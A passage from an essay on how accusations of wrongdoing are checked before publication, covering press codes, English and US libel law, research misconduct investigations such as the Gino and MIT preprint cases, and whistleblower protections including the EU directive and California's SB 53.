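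Asking for comment matters even more when a paper has to protect its sources. A *Times* columnist criticized an international parliamentary body, relying on one confidential source. The paper couldn't show IPSO what the source had said, had not found other support and had not asked the complainant for comment, so it could not show that it had taken care. IPSO found no breach by the *Daily Mail*, which also used confidential sources for a story about Tony Blair, but had several of them, contacted both parties to the disputed phone call and printed Blair's denial.

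Papers have less reason to seek comment when the evidence is already public. A Brighton paper quoted comments that a campaigner had posted on social media, and IPSO did not fault it for failing to reach her first. A blogger who quotes a lab's published safety policy accurately could rely on the same reasoning, though only for the quotation. If she adds that the lab has secretly abandoned the policy, she needs other evidence and probably an answer from the lab.

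### How a newsroom asks

Before anyone contacts the subject, the reporter and editor list each damaging claim the story will make and check what supports it. Doing this late is risky because the headline may then include a claim that wasn't in the letter asking the subject for comment.

At Channel 4, the producers draft the letter with input from the commissioning editor and a lawyer. It has to contain enough information for a proper answer, and Ofcom's *Guidance notes on Section Seven* (2021) specify that this includes the arguments and evidence the programme will feature. For the March test, "We are working on a piece about your safety practices" would be too vague to answer. A usable letter might read: "We will report that you did not run the test described in your March safety report, and that two managers knew this. Please reply by 5 p.m. on Thursday."

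IPSO ruled against *Press Gazette*, a trade magazine about journalism, over a 2025 story. According to the magazine's own report of the ruling, it had emailed a former councillor five days before publication and described the story's general angle. IPSO found that the magazine had not taken enough care, because the email did not mention that the story would report a disputed admission by him.

The councillor also said he never got the email, because it went to his old council address. A newsroom can reduce the risk of a missed request by trying a second route, such as a phone call, and asking for confirmation. It should also record when it made the request, whom it approached and what it told them, since a regulator or court may want to see the record.

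Channel 4's criteria for setting a reply deadline are how serious the allegations are, how much of the story is already public and how well the subject is able to respond. IPSO has come closest to setting a minimum in its ruling on a complaint by Premier Inn, a large hotel chain. *Mail Online* gave the company's press office ninety minutes to answer a claim that a hotel had turned away homeless people. The company's comment arrived too late for publication, and the story turned out to be inaccurate. IPSO ruled that the time was inadequate because nothing about the story was urgent.

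Subjects often ask for more time. An editor can ask what they expect to find and when they will have it. "Our engineer is back on Monday and can export the test logs" is a reason to wait until Monday. "These claims are false and we need two weeks" is a much weaker reason, though a small organization facing twenty allegations may need that long. The editor can also ask for the most important document first, or publish the claims the subject accepts and hold back the rest.

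A newsroom that waits for a reply may lose the story. One of the journalists whom *Effective Aspersions* consulted about Nonlinear said that subjects sometimes ask for more time and then publish a denial first. Newsrooms usually protect themselves by having the piece edited, checked by a lawyer and ready to publish before they send the letter, so that they can respond within minutes. The letter can also state that the newsroom will publish early if the subject does. The drawback of both precautions is that editors who have finished a piece are less willing to rewrite it when the reply turns out to be good.

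The broadcaster has to represent the substance of a reply fairly but need not reproduce all of it. If a subject withdraws a statement or marks it "not for publication", the broadcaster can respect that, but Ofcom still expects the programme to reflect any material facts that would be unfair to leave out. For example, if the lab sends its test log off the record, the broadcaster cannot ignore it.

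If the reply includes a threat to sue, Channel 4's *Producers Handbook* forbids any response until a programme lawyer has advised. A duty lawyer is available out of hours.

### What English libel law adds

In an English libel case, the publisher has to prove that a damaging statement of fact is substantially true. If a confidential source won't testify, the publisher may have no evidence to put before the court. Publishers have therefore relied heavily on a defence for stories in the public interest, which can succeed even if the story was wrong.

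The House of Lords created the modern form of that defence in *Reynolds v Times Newspapers* (1999). The *Sunday Times* had accused Albert Reynolds, who had recently resigned as Ireland's prime minister, of misleading his parliament. The paper did not tell its British readers about the explanation he had already given parliament, and the defence failed.

Lord Nicholls listed ten factors for judges to weigh in such cases. They included the seriousness of the allegation, the reliability of the source, the steps taken to verify the story, its urgency, whether the paper had sought comment and whether it had printed the gist of the claimant's side. He said that the claimant may have information nobody else has, but that seeking comment will not always be necessary.

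In *Jameel v Wall Street Journal Europe* (2006), the newspaper had reported that Saudi authorities were monitoring certain bank accounts, including those of a business group. It contacted the group shortly before publication, and a representative asked for a day's delay because the head of the group was abroad. The paper refused, but its libel defence still succeeded. Since the alleged monitoring was secret, the head of the group could have said little except that he knew nothing about it.

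A lab accused of skipping a test is much better placed to respond, because its own records could settle the matter. The judges' reasoning suggests that refusing to wait for a reply is harder to defend when the accused could have contributed more.

Section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013 replaced the *Reynolds* defence. A defendant must now show that the statement was on a matter of public interest and that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. Courts consider all the circumstances and make allowance for editorial judgment. The *Reynolds* factors remain useful but are not a checklist. In *Serafin v Malkiewicz* (2020), which concerned a small Polish-language magazine, the Supreme Court held that it was too strong to call asking for comment a "requirement", but added that failing to ask may still be enough to defeat the defence.

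The section also protects an accurate and impartial account of a dispute to which the claimant is a party. Someone who reports what both Nonlinear and its former employees said, without taking sides, might not have to verify either version. Writers lose this protection if they argue that one side is right, as most callout posts do.

The defence can also stop applying after publication. In *Banks v Cadwalladr*, the courts accepted that a journalist had reasonably believed that publishing her talk about a political donor was in the public interest, but held that this belief stopped being reasonable after official findings undermined her allegation. In 2023 the Court of Appeal found her liable for the talk's continued publication. Blog posts stay online for years, so a writer who receives convincing evidence in the comments can't safely leave the original text unchanged.

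None of this gives the accused an enforceable right to be warned before publication. Max Mosley, the former head of motor racing's governing body, sought such a right after a newspaper exposed his private life in 2008. He had won damages, but argued that money could not restore his privacy and that the law should have required the paper to tell him first, so that he could ask a judge to stop the story. In *Mosley v United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights declined to impose that duty. It feared that the duty would discourage legitimate reporting, and doubted that it would work, since the law would have to exempt stories in the public interest and some papers would publish anyway and pay the fine.

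Mosley's argument is stronger for privacy than for libel, because a correction can repair some of the damage from a false accusation but cannot make a secret private again. English judges rarely block an allegedly libellous story in advance if the publisher intends to prove it true, so a critic who warns an AI company is unlikely to face an injunction for libel. The risk is greater if she relies on confidential documents or has signed a non-disclosure agreement, because the company can then sue for breach of confidence.

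### What American law adds

American law protects publishers much more. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that public officials suing over their official conduct must prove "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to public figures. The term means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, which has little to do with spite. The claimant must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence.

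*St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) made recklessness hard to prove. A political candidate in Louisiana had read out on television a union member's sworn accusations against a deputy sheriff, without checking them and knowing little about his source. The Court held that this was not reckless, because the test was whether he actually had serious doubts about the accusations, not whether a sensible person would have investigated further.

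The justices acknowledged the objection that such a test rewards ignorance. A blogger who sincerely believes her source and asks nobody else may be safer than one who investigates and finds reasons for doubt. The justices accepted this to protect debate, but warned that claiming good faith would not always succeed as a defense. A jury could still find recklessness if the publisher relied on an unverified anonymous phone call or had obvious reasons to distrust the source.

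*Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) narrowed the gap between journalism codes and libel law. An Ohio newspaper printed a woman's claim that a candidate for judge had offered her and her sister jobs and trips in return for help in discrediting his opponent. The paper did not interview the sister, who was present at the key conversations, or listen to a recording the candidate had supplied. The Supreme Court upheld a $200,000 award to the candidate, reasoning that deliberately avoiding the truth can show actual malice, although a failure to investigate is not enough by itself.

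The Court in *Harte-Hanks* noted that denials are commonplace, so a bare denial does not stop anyone from publishing. But if a blogger receives a dated test log an hour before her deadline and decides not to open it, the lab's lawyers can use that decision as stronger evidence against her than a denial.

Under the republication rule, anyone who repeats a libel is generally liable as though they had made the statement themselves, and English law has a similar rule. Writing "a former employee alleges" or "I have heard, but can't confirm" does not shift responsibility to the source. Attribution and stated doubts can still help, because they affect what readers take the post to mean and what the writer can be shown to have believed. The rule also has exceptions, notably for fair reports of court proceedings and official documents.

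A separate American statute, Section 230, generally protects websites from liability for what their users write. If a blogger posts an accusation on LessWrong, the accused would normally have to sue the blogger, not the forum. The statute would not normally protect a site from liability for posts its own staff write as part of their work.

After publication, the accused cannot force an American newspaper to print a reply. Florida once gave political candidates that right, and Pat Tornillo, who was running for the state legislature, invoked it after the *Miami Herald* attacked him. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law. It held that the state cannot decide what a newspaper prints, and that editors might avoid controversy if they had to print a reply to every attack. France and Germany do give people a legal right to reply in the press.

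An American blogger can therefore close her comments and refuse to link to a response, but she would gain little from doing so on a forum where the accused can also post.

### A blogger without an editor or lawyer

Suppose two former employees tell a blogger that a seven-person AI safety nonprofit falsely told its main funder it had run certain experiments. The blogger writes in her spare time and has no editor, lawyer or insurance. She finds both sources credible and wants to post the story tonight.

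None of the codes stops her, because IPSO's authority rests on contracts she hasn't signed, Ofcom regulates broadcasters, and the SPJ has no enforcement power. She may also lack the help that comes with the codes. Shah, in *Free, non-binding and confidential*, describes how IPSO advises journalists and editors before publication, including on how to approach a subject for comment, but a pseudonymous forum user isn't an obvious candidate for that advice.

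Under English law she would struggle to defend a libel claim. A company that trades for profit has to show that a libel has caused or is likely to cause serious financial loss, but a nonprofit needs to show only serious harm to its reputation. An accusation that it deceived its main funder would probably meet that test. She would then have to prove that the experiments never took place, or persuade a judge that publishing was reasonable. The first would be hard because the nonprofit holds the records, and the second because there was no urgency and she didn't ask the nonprofit for comment.

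A court might make some allowance for an amateur. In *Economou v de Freitas* (2018), the Court of Appeal upheld the defence of a bereaved father who had contributed to press stories without making all the checks expected of a reporter. But he could expect the journalists to make their own inquiries, and a blogger who publishes her own posts can't rely on anyone else to do that.

In the United States, what a nonprofit must prove to win a libel suit depends largely on whether it counts as a public figure. A frontier lab almost certainly does, so it would have to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A nonprofit known mainly to its funders and a few hundred researchers may be a private party, and most states require private parties to prove only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Someone who accuses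 a seven-person nonprofit can therefore be legally required to take more care than someone who accuses OpenAI. That seems roughly right, since a mistaken post can do much more damage to the small nonprofit, though few bloggers are likely to know about the difference.

A writer's lack of journalistic credentials makes little difference in libel law. In *Obsidian Finance v. Cox* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that a blogger had the same constitutional protection as the institutional press, whether or not she had tried to get both sides of the story. But a jury deciding whether a writer took reasonable care could still hold a failure to seek comment against her.

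If she emails the nonprofit tonight, lists the three experiments and waits a week, she improves her legal position in both countries. The nonprofit may send data files that disprove the allegation, or admit that one experiment was late and the other two never happened. If it sends nothing, she can show a judge exactly what she asked. Once she has asked, she must read any reply and change the post if necessary.

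Even a good defence costs money. In England the loser usually pays much of the winner's costs, while American litigants normally pay their own. Many American states, however, let defendants seek early dismissal of weak suits over public debate, and some award them legal fees. American courts also refuse to enforce a foreign libel judgment unless it meets American free-speech standards or the defendant would have lost in an American court anyway. An American blogger who accuses a London nonprofit therefore faces less risk from an English court than a critic living in London does.

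### Whether professional norms bind amateurs

Geoffrey Miller, a longtime participant in the rationalist community around LessWrong, argued in a comment on the Nonlinear post that people who do investigative journalism should meet its standards. According to *Effective Aspersions*, most readers rejected this. Some replied that in many cases the standards exist to protect the professionals. Others thought the standards were too demanding for work that was already thankless.

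The first reply is partly right. Channel 4 tells producers to seek a response partly for legal reasons, and a record of having asked helps in court even if nobody cared about the answers. The committee that writes the Editors' Code consists mostly of editors, and it has decided not to require editors to notify people before publishing stories about them. Broadcasters generally refuse to show subjects a programme in advance, which protects the broadcasters' editorial control even when a preview would catch mistakes. An amateur has no strong reason to refuse previews.

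Seeking comment can protect both the publisher and the accused. It reduces the risk of a lawsuit largely because it reduces the risk of publishing something false, and an amateur with no legal department needs that protection more than a broadcaster does. Lord Nicholls's reason for seeking comment, that the accused may know things nobody else does, applies whether or not the writer is paid.

Organizations outside conventional newsrooms have adopted the norm too. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) is an American watchdog group that investigates federal agencies and campaigns for reform. POGO's *Journalism Ethics Policy* includes a duty to seek out the subjects of a story, nearly identical to the one in the SPJ code.

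The complaint about the burden is more persuasive for legal review than for asking for comment. An amateur can't have a lawyer read every draft, but can email the people accused. *Effective Aspersions* describes how its author wrote about a feud in an obscure online subculture while studying law full time. Before publishing, the author repeatedly asked the people accused to check the claims about them, even though they were not very communicative.

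However, asking for comment can be risky for writers without an institution behind them. Sarah Ward, a journalist who edits a local news outlet on Substack, published four articles about the former councillor in the *Press Gazette* case and emailed him for comment as she went. He complained to the police, and an officer warned her that she faced arrest if she contacted him again. *Press Gazette* reported that an assistant chief constable later apologized. A national newspaper could have passed the warning to its lawyers, but a blogger might reasonably have stopped asking. One detailed letter with a clear deadline is less likely to look like harassment than a string of messages, and gives the accused a better chance to answer.

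## Investigation before disclosure: how research misconduct cases are handled

A blogger who asks an organization for comment has to rely on whatever it sends back. A university has more power over the evidence when one of its scientists is accused of faking research, and it investigates before going public. It takes control of the records, hears both sides in private, and names the scientist only after finding against them, if at all.

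### The federal procedure

American institutions that want federal health research money must follow a regulation called 42 CFR Part 93. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the current text, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct*, in 2024, and it applies to allegations that institutions receive on or after January 1, 2026. It covers only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, so it doesn't apply to a complaint about a bullying director. Inventing safety results would count as fabrication, but the regulation would apply to a lab accused of this only if the research had federal health funding or the lab had sought it.

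| Stage | What the institution decides | Time limit | What the accused receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Whether the allegation falls under the rule and is credible and specific enough to lead to evidence | "Promptly" | No notice required |
| Inquiry | Whether the allegation may have substance | 90 days, or longer with written reasons | Written notice, and a chance to comment on the inquiry report |
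| Investigation | Whether misconduct occurred and who committed it | 180 days, unless federal officials extend it | Interview transcripts, the draft report and its evidence, and 30 days to comment |

An official can drop a complaint at the assessment stage if it gives investigators nothing to look for. The anonymous charge that Conjecture had misled unnamed officials might have failed at that stage, unless its authors gave investigators details they did not publish. The inquiry cannot end in a finding of misconduct, because its only purpose is to decide whether a full investigation is justified.

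The institution must try to notify the accused in writing by the time the inquiry starts. Whenever possible, it must secure the data, notebooks and other records before or when it gives notice. This addresses the common worry that the accused will alter the files once notified. A critic cannot seize a lab's records, but she can save copies of its public web pages and posted data before she writes to it.

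During the investigation, the institution must interview the accused, the person who complained and any other available witness who seems to know something relevant, including witnesses the accused suggests. The accused can't sit in on the other interviews but gets the transcripts. British broadcasters have to disclose much less, since they can describe an allegation without handing over the evidence.

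To find misconduct, the institution must show on the balance of probabilities that the accused departed significantly from accepted practice in the field, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest error is not misconduct, and investigators must give due weight to credible evidence of it, though the accused must prove any affirmative defense to the same standard. Suppose a lab's safety report says a test ran in March when it ran in April. A critic can prove the report wrong with one dated log, but she needs further evidence to show that anyone lied. It is easy to confuse these two claims in a callout post.

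Under the HHS rule, if the accused claims to have the research records but refuses to provide them, the refusal also counts as evidence of misconduct. So does deliberately destroying the records after learning of the allegation.

Until the institution reaches a final decision, it may reveal the names of the accused, the complainant and the witnesses only to people who need to know, such as journal editors or co-authors. If it finds no misconduct, it must make reasonable efforts to restore the accused's reputation on request. An institution that drops a complaint at the first stage must keep enough records for the federal Office of Research Integrity to review the decision later, even if the public never hears of the case.

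The deadlines add up to about ten months, including the 30 days an institution has to start an investigation after deciding on one. Reliable averages for real cases are hard to find, partly because the cases are confidential. When HHS estimated the paperwork, it allowed for 230 draft reports a year and 230 requests for more time, or one extension per investigation. It used the same number for nearly every step, so the figure for extensions may be only a cautious upper limit. HHS had planned a 60-day limit for inquiries but raised it to 90 after institutions asked for more flexibility.

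### Warning readers in the meantime

People go on citing a paper while it is under investigation. Journal editors can partly remedy this with an expression of concern, a notice to readers that a doubt about the paper is unresolved. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body for journals, revised its guidance on these notices in 2025. Under COPE's flowcharts, an editor who suspects fabricated data should first raise the concerns with the authors, without accusing them, and approach their employer if the answer is unsatisfactory or never comes. The editor can publish an expression of concern if the matter drags on.

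Inman's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists grounds for such a notice, including an investigation that is still under way, an employer that refuses to investigate, and authors who cannot immediately supply information an editor has requested. Library Learning Space reports that under the new guidance, editors shouldn't let a slow investigation or uncooperative authors delay a notice. COPE set no deadline because cases vary too much.

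A journal can use an expression of concern to warn readers about a paper without deciding who is to blame, much as Ross would separate managing a risk from punishing a person. Part 93 also allows this, because its confidentiality section does not stop an institution from "acknowledging that data may be unreliable" while it investigates the researcher in private. An outside evaluator could similarly tell readers not to rely on a lab's March test until the lab releases the log. Readers are more likely to mistake the evaluator's notice for an accusation than a journal's, because scientists have seen expressions of concern before and know that some of them end with the paper cleared.

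### Harvard and Data Colada

Data Colada is a blog on which the behavioral scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons check published research. In 2021 they and a group of anonymous researchers found what they considered evidence of fraud in papers co-authored by Francesca Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School. Gino denies fabricating data. Before posting anything about the findings, the bloggers gave the school an 18-page report on four studies.

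Harvard's investigation took much longer than the federal timetable would suggest. The Harvard Crimson reports that the school received an anonymous complaint about Gino on October 12, 2021, and that its dean opened an inquiry three days later. A committee of three faculty members then spent 11 months interviewing Gino and other witnesses, examining her files and having an outside firm analyze the data. One of her two main defenses was that there had been honest errors, probably by research assistants. In March 2023, 17 months after the complaint, the committee sent the dean its final report, which found that she had committed misconduct.

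By June, Harvard had put Gino on leave and was asking journals to retract the papers. On June 17, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) published *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, the first of four posts. It examined an experiment on whether people cheat less when they sign an honesty pledge at the top of a form. The data file, which was already public, listed participants almost perfectly in order. Eight rows were duplicated or out of sequence, and they showed a very large effect in the predicted direction. Excel keeps a hidden record of the order in which it calculates formulas, and that record suggested someone had moved several of the rows from one experimental group to another by hand.

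Any reader could download the file and repeat the analysis. For the other studies, the bloggers thought the original survey records would provide "airtight evidence" of fraud or of their own mistake, but they couldn't see those records. Harvard could get them where they still existed, so a private complaint was worth making even though the bloggers already had strong evidence.

The process was confidential for the Data Colada bloggers too, which limited what they learned from the answer. They knew that Harvard had requested retractions and had heard from faculty members that the internal report was about 1,200 pages long, but they did not have Gino's side. Data Colada's *Policy on Soliciting Feedback From Authors* (2019) promises to send the people discussed a draft seven days before a post is published. The bloggers skipped that step, citing the nature of the post, Harvard's presumed vetting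 of the claims, the retraction requests, and discussion that had already begun on social media and among science journalists.

The retraction requests are the best of these reasons, because they meant an institution with access to the records had already heard Gino and rejected her account. The spreading rumors were a reason to avoid a back-and-forth lasting several weeks, but hardly a reason not to send Gino a draft and give her two or three days to respond. Uri and colleagues could assume she had already answered the allegations in their original report, but the posts also contained new analyses, and a draft would have let her point out any errors in them.

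Although the bloggers had waited for Harvard, Gino sued them, the university and its business school dean for $25 million in August 2023. *Our (First?) Day In Court* (Leif, Joe and Uri, 2024) explains the bloggers' defense that their conclusion was an opinion, not a false statement of fact, because they had drawn it from data they published. In September 2024 the judge dismissed the defamation claims against Harvard and the bloggers. *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question* (Ethier, 2026) reports that he also ruled that Gino was a public figure, which would have required her to prove actual malice.

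The lawsuit also ended much of the confidentiality. Harvard's report became part of the court record, and in November 2023 the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and *The New Yorker* asked the judge to unseal it. The judge released most of it in March 2024. Harvard made its final decision in May 2025, when it revoked Gino's tenure. It had not revoked any professor's tenure since it formalized its modern tenure rules about eighty years earlier.

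Gino's objections to the process are serious, whatever the truth about the data. As Ethier recounts them, Harvard waited months to tell her about the investigation, stopped her from questioning witnesses freely, and made her prove her innocence. She also complains that a limit of two advisers kept her from hiring her own data expert. The school also wrote an interim misconduct policy as it began looking into her work. Part 93 would have addressed some of these complaints, since it requires early notice and puts the burden of proof on the institution, but it doesn't let the accused question witnesses either.

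On November 2, 2026, the judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's remaining claims. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) quotes his view that Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis". He also wrote that the timing of the interim policy deserved scrutiny but did not prove that Harvard had aimed the policy at Gino. An organization can avoid that suspicion by writing its procedure before it has anyone to accuse. Gino had also alleged a secret deal in which the dean got the bloggers to delay publishing, but the judge found only hearsay to support it.

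He did not decide whether Gino had committed misconduct. Later that month she asked him to reconsider her contract claim. Her lawyers argue, among other things, that his approach undermines Harvard's requirement of "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the federal one (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). Harvard has countersued her for defamation, alleging that she gave it a falsified dataset. She denies this, and the claim is still pending.

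The private investigation gave Harvard time to gather evidence that no outsider could have obtained. Its main drawback was that other researchers spent about twenty months relying on papers that the university had been told might be fraudulent. An expression of concern in early 2022 could have warned them without naming a culprit, although people would have suspected Gino because she was an author of all four papers.

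### MIT and the AI preprint

MIT moved faster but explained less. In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics posted a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed, about an AI tool at a large materials company. It reported that the tool had helped 1,018 scientists discover more materials and file more patents, and that most of the benefit went to those who were already the best. Within weeks a witness cited it in testimony to Congress.

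On January 5, 2025, Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, emailed the student's mentors, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, to question the paper's integrity. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that Elkan wondered why a company with such valuable software was not boasting about it. The professors looked into the matter and took it to MIT's disciplinary committee in February.

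The committee worked in confidence, so few people outside knew there was a problem. On March 5 the student presented the work at an online workshop. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* says the Congressional Research Service, which briefs American lawmakers, also referred to the paper. It appears to have done so in a report on generative AI at work, published later in March. A short notice in February that MIT was reviewing the data might have prevented both the presentation and the reference, and it need not have mentioned the student's conduct.

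On May 16, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT had told the student to withdraw the preprint, and when he did not, it asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor said they were going public because the paper was influencing discussions of AI and science even without formal publication.

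MIT said that student privacy laws and its own policy prevented it from disclosing the outcome of the review. It did not explain what was wrong with the data, so readers had to trust the university. They had good reasons to do so, since MIT was disowning work that had brought it attention, and two of the paper's most prominent supporters had signed a statement against it. But other researchers could not learn from the statement which checks had failed or whether any part of the study was real.

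The student also had little privacy. The statement did not name him, but his name was on the paper. It said that the author was no longer at MIT and that the university was acting "to mitigate the effects of misconduct". Readers could infer roughly what the committee had concluded without seeing the evidence or his answer. In a message to fellow students that month, he admitted faking an agreement to use the data but maintained that the data were real.

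Journalists later supplied some of the missing evidence. Elkan knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning. Both told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data with the student. MIT could probably have said which kinds of company it had contacted, if any, without disclosing anything from the student's disciplinary file.

### Posting at once

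Critics can also bypass the institution. On PubPeer, a website launched in 2012, anyone can comment on a published paper, anonymously if they like, and the authors usually find out after the comment is posted. Commenters are told to rely on information that others can verify and not to accuse anyone of misconduct. A PubPeer user who noticed the eight misplaced rows in 2021 could have pointed them out that evening and asked how they got there.

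This works well for evidence that is already public. Readers can look at the file, the author can explain it, and a commenter who is mistaken has said only that some rows are out of order. But the comment also warns the author, and may do so before anyone has secured the private records. PubPeer's rule against accusations doesn't fully protect reputations, because scientists know that a comment about duplicated images or misplaced rows tends to imply misconduct.

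The same method works for much criticism of AI labs. If a lab's published benchmark scores don't match its own code, a critic can post the discrepancy and ask about it. The method is much less useful for the former employee with the email about the March test, because readers can't examine the lab's records and publishing the email might identify her.

### What AI organizations have instead

Hardly anyone can make an AI lab or safety organization open its files outside a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry. A company can investigate itself, as Harvard did, but Harvard at least had a written policy and a committee of tenured professors, and a judge eventually read its report.

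Some universities adopted misconduct procedures because federal health agencies may release research money only to institutions that have promised to follow the federal misconduct rule. Foundations that fund AI safety work could similarly require grantees to keep records of their experiments and let an agreed outsider inspect them after a credible complaint. This would cover many small nonprofits, but not a lab funded by investors and customers. It would also give more power to funders, who may be reluctant to find out that they suppported a fraud.

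Some organizations are also too small to investigate themselves without a conflict of interest. Part 93 lets institutions in this position report every allegation to the Office of Research Integrity, which helps them devise a process. A seven-person safety organization whose director is accused has the same problem, but there is no equivalent office to help it.

Effective altruism's nearest equivalent is the Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism. It hears complaints about people and organizations and advises others in the movement on how to respond. Pace criticized the team in 2023 for policing too little. Chana, one of its managers, replied that the team does not see pursuing justice as its mission and rarely publishes its findings. Write-ups take a lot of time, and people often ask the team to keep what they say confidential. Sometimes the team doesn't have a complainant's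 permission to ask the other person for their side.

That last restriction sets the team apart from a university such as Harvard, which could check an accusation against survey records and emails without relying on the accuser's word. If the Community Health team can neither demand records nor speak to the accused, it may have only one account, and by the reasoning about single sources, one account should seldom be enough to justify serious consequences. Yet an organization can lose opportunities because of confidential complaints, as Nonlinear did.

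A commenter who replied to Chana agreed that not telling the accused the details was a drawback, but thought the team could reasonably be less strict than a criminal court because people risk losing jobs and status, not their freedom. The comparison with research misconduct weakens this argument, since scientists under investigation risk the same losses and get to see the evidence. A better defense of the team is that it cannot protect complainants as a university can. Part 93 requires institutions to protect people who complain in good faith from retaliation, while the team can do little about a director who retaliates in private.

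Outsiders also can't easily tell how well the team does its work. The same commenter pointed out that people hear about the cases it handles badly but may never hear about those it handles well. The team has published anonymized summaries, including 19 cases of interpersonal harm from a twelve-month period around 2021, which give some idea of what it does but can't show whether it treated the accused fairly. It could adopt the federal practice of recording each decision for an outsider to review, which would reveal the details to at most one more person.

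Communities can also set up an inquiry for a single case. *Effective Aspersions* holds up as a model an inquiry into a rationalist meetup organizer. The investigators published an account of what they believed had happened, which the Community Health team usually doesn't do. They left out the allegations they could not support, so the organizer did not have to live down unsubstantiated claims.

Leaving out the other allegations also has a drawback. An allegation that investigators can't substantiate may still be true, and someone with a similar story might have come forward after reading it. Under Part 93, the final report must address every allegation and explain in detail why the committee rejected any of them, but the institution doesn't have to publish that report. A volunteer inquiry could likewise keep the full list in a private file, so that whoever investigates a later complaint about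 the same person can consult it.

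## When insiders may go public

A university can investigate a scientist because it can seize the lab's notebooks. At an AI company, often only staff can see the equivalent records. An engineer may have heard a manager cancel a planned test, or know which colleague would have run it, while an outside critic has only the published safety report.

Employees have duties to their company that outside critics don't. They have usually signed a confidentiality agreement, and some of what it covers should stay secret, such as the details of a security flaw that attackers could exploit. Advance notice is also riskier for them. An outsider who tells a lab what she plans to post might get a letter from its lawyers, while an employee might lose her job and her access to the evidence before she publishes.

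Whistleblower laws let an employee report an allegation to a person or agency with the power to investigate, who can then put it to the company in her place. The laws also forbid her employer to retaliate. In most countries this protection is strongest for reports to the employer or a regulator and weakest, if it exists at all, for posts on social media.

### Reporting in stages

Laws that protect public disclosure at all usually attach extra conditions to it, because a false allegation does more harm as its audience grows. A manager can clear up a mistaken report in an afternoon, and a regulator can check the records without publicly naming whom it suspects, but nobody can recall a post that thousands of people have read.

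In Britain, for example, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reports wrongdoing to her employer if she reasonably believes that her information tends to show wrongdoing and that reporting it is in the public interest. If she goes to a newspaper, she must normally also believe on reasonable grounds that the allegation is substantially true, and must not be acting for personal gain. She must have raised the matter before, or have had good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Even then, a tribunal asks whether going public was reasonable in all the circumstances.

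The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, sets more definite time limits. An employee can report to her organization or go straight to a public authority. Either must normally acknowledge the report within seven days. It then has up to three months to tell her what it has done or plans to do, though an authority can take up to six in justified cases.

Article 15 of the directive, headed *Public disclosures*, protects an employee who goes public in any of these situations:

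- She has reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that there may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

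An employee who goes to her company and then to an authority could wait six to nine months before their inaction entitles her to publish. Data Colada normally gives the people it criticizes seven days to respond. The longer wait is reasonable when an authority is actually investigating, since it can obtain records that a blogger can't. The wait is less suitable for an AI lab that might release several models in nine months, so the emergency exception matters more there. Fear of the employer alone does not clearly justify skipping the authority, because the retaliation exception depends on what would happen if she reported to the authority.

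An insider must have had reasonable grounds to believe her information was true when she reported it, but she keeps her protection even if it turns out to be wrong. The directive counts "reasonable suspicions" about breaches as information. It also covers contractors, volunteers, board members, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer for her report.

Staff at an authority who receive a report through the wrong channel may not reveal anything that could identify the person who made it or the person it accuses. Private organizations with fewer than 50 workers generally don't have to set up an internal channel, so at a seven-person safety organization, the only person to report to may be the director the report is about.

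Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. Before then, an employee had to connect her complaint to an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. She can now rely on it if, for example, her company conceals a serious incident that the Act requires it to report. The directive also covers conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without breaking the rule, but it doesn't cover dangers that no rule addresses. Its protections take effect through national laws, so the details vary by country, and an employee in San Francisco would normally have to rely on American law.

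If a country has its own system for protecting people who give information directly to the press, that system applies instead of the conditions in Article 15 of the directive. Sweden has such a system, mainly for public employees.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and imposes extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It does not cover safety organizations that train no such model.

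The main protection in California's SB 53 is for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, argues that this probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but that a court may have to decide. It does not include contractors, although labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. The state legislature removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

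A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, whereas New York protects employees who report a serious danger to one person.

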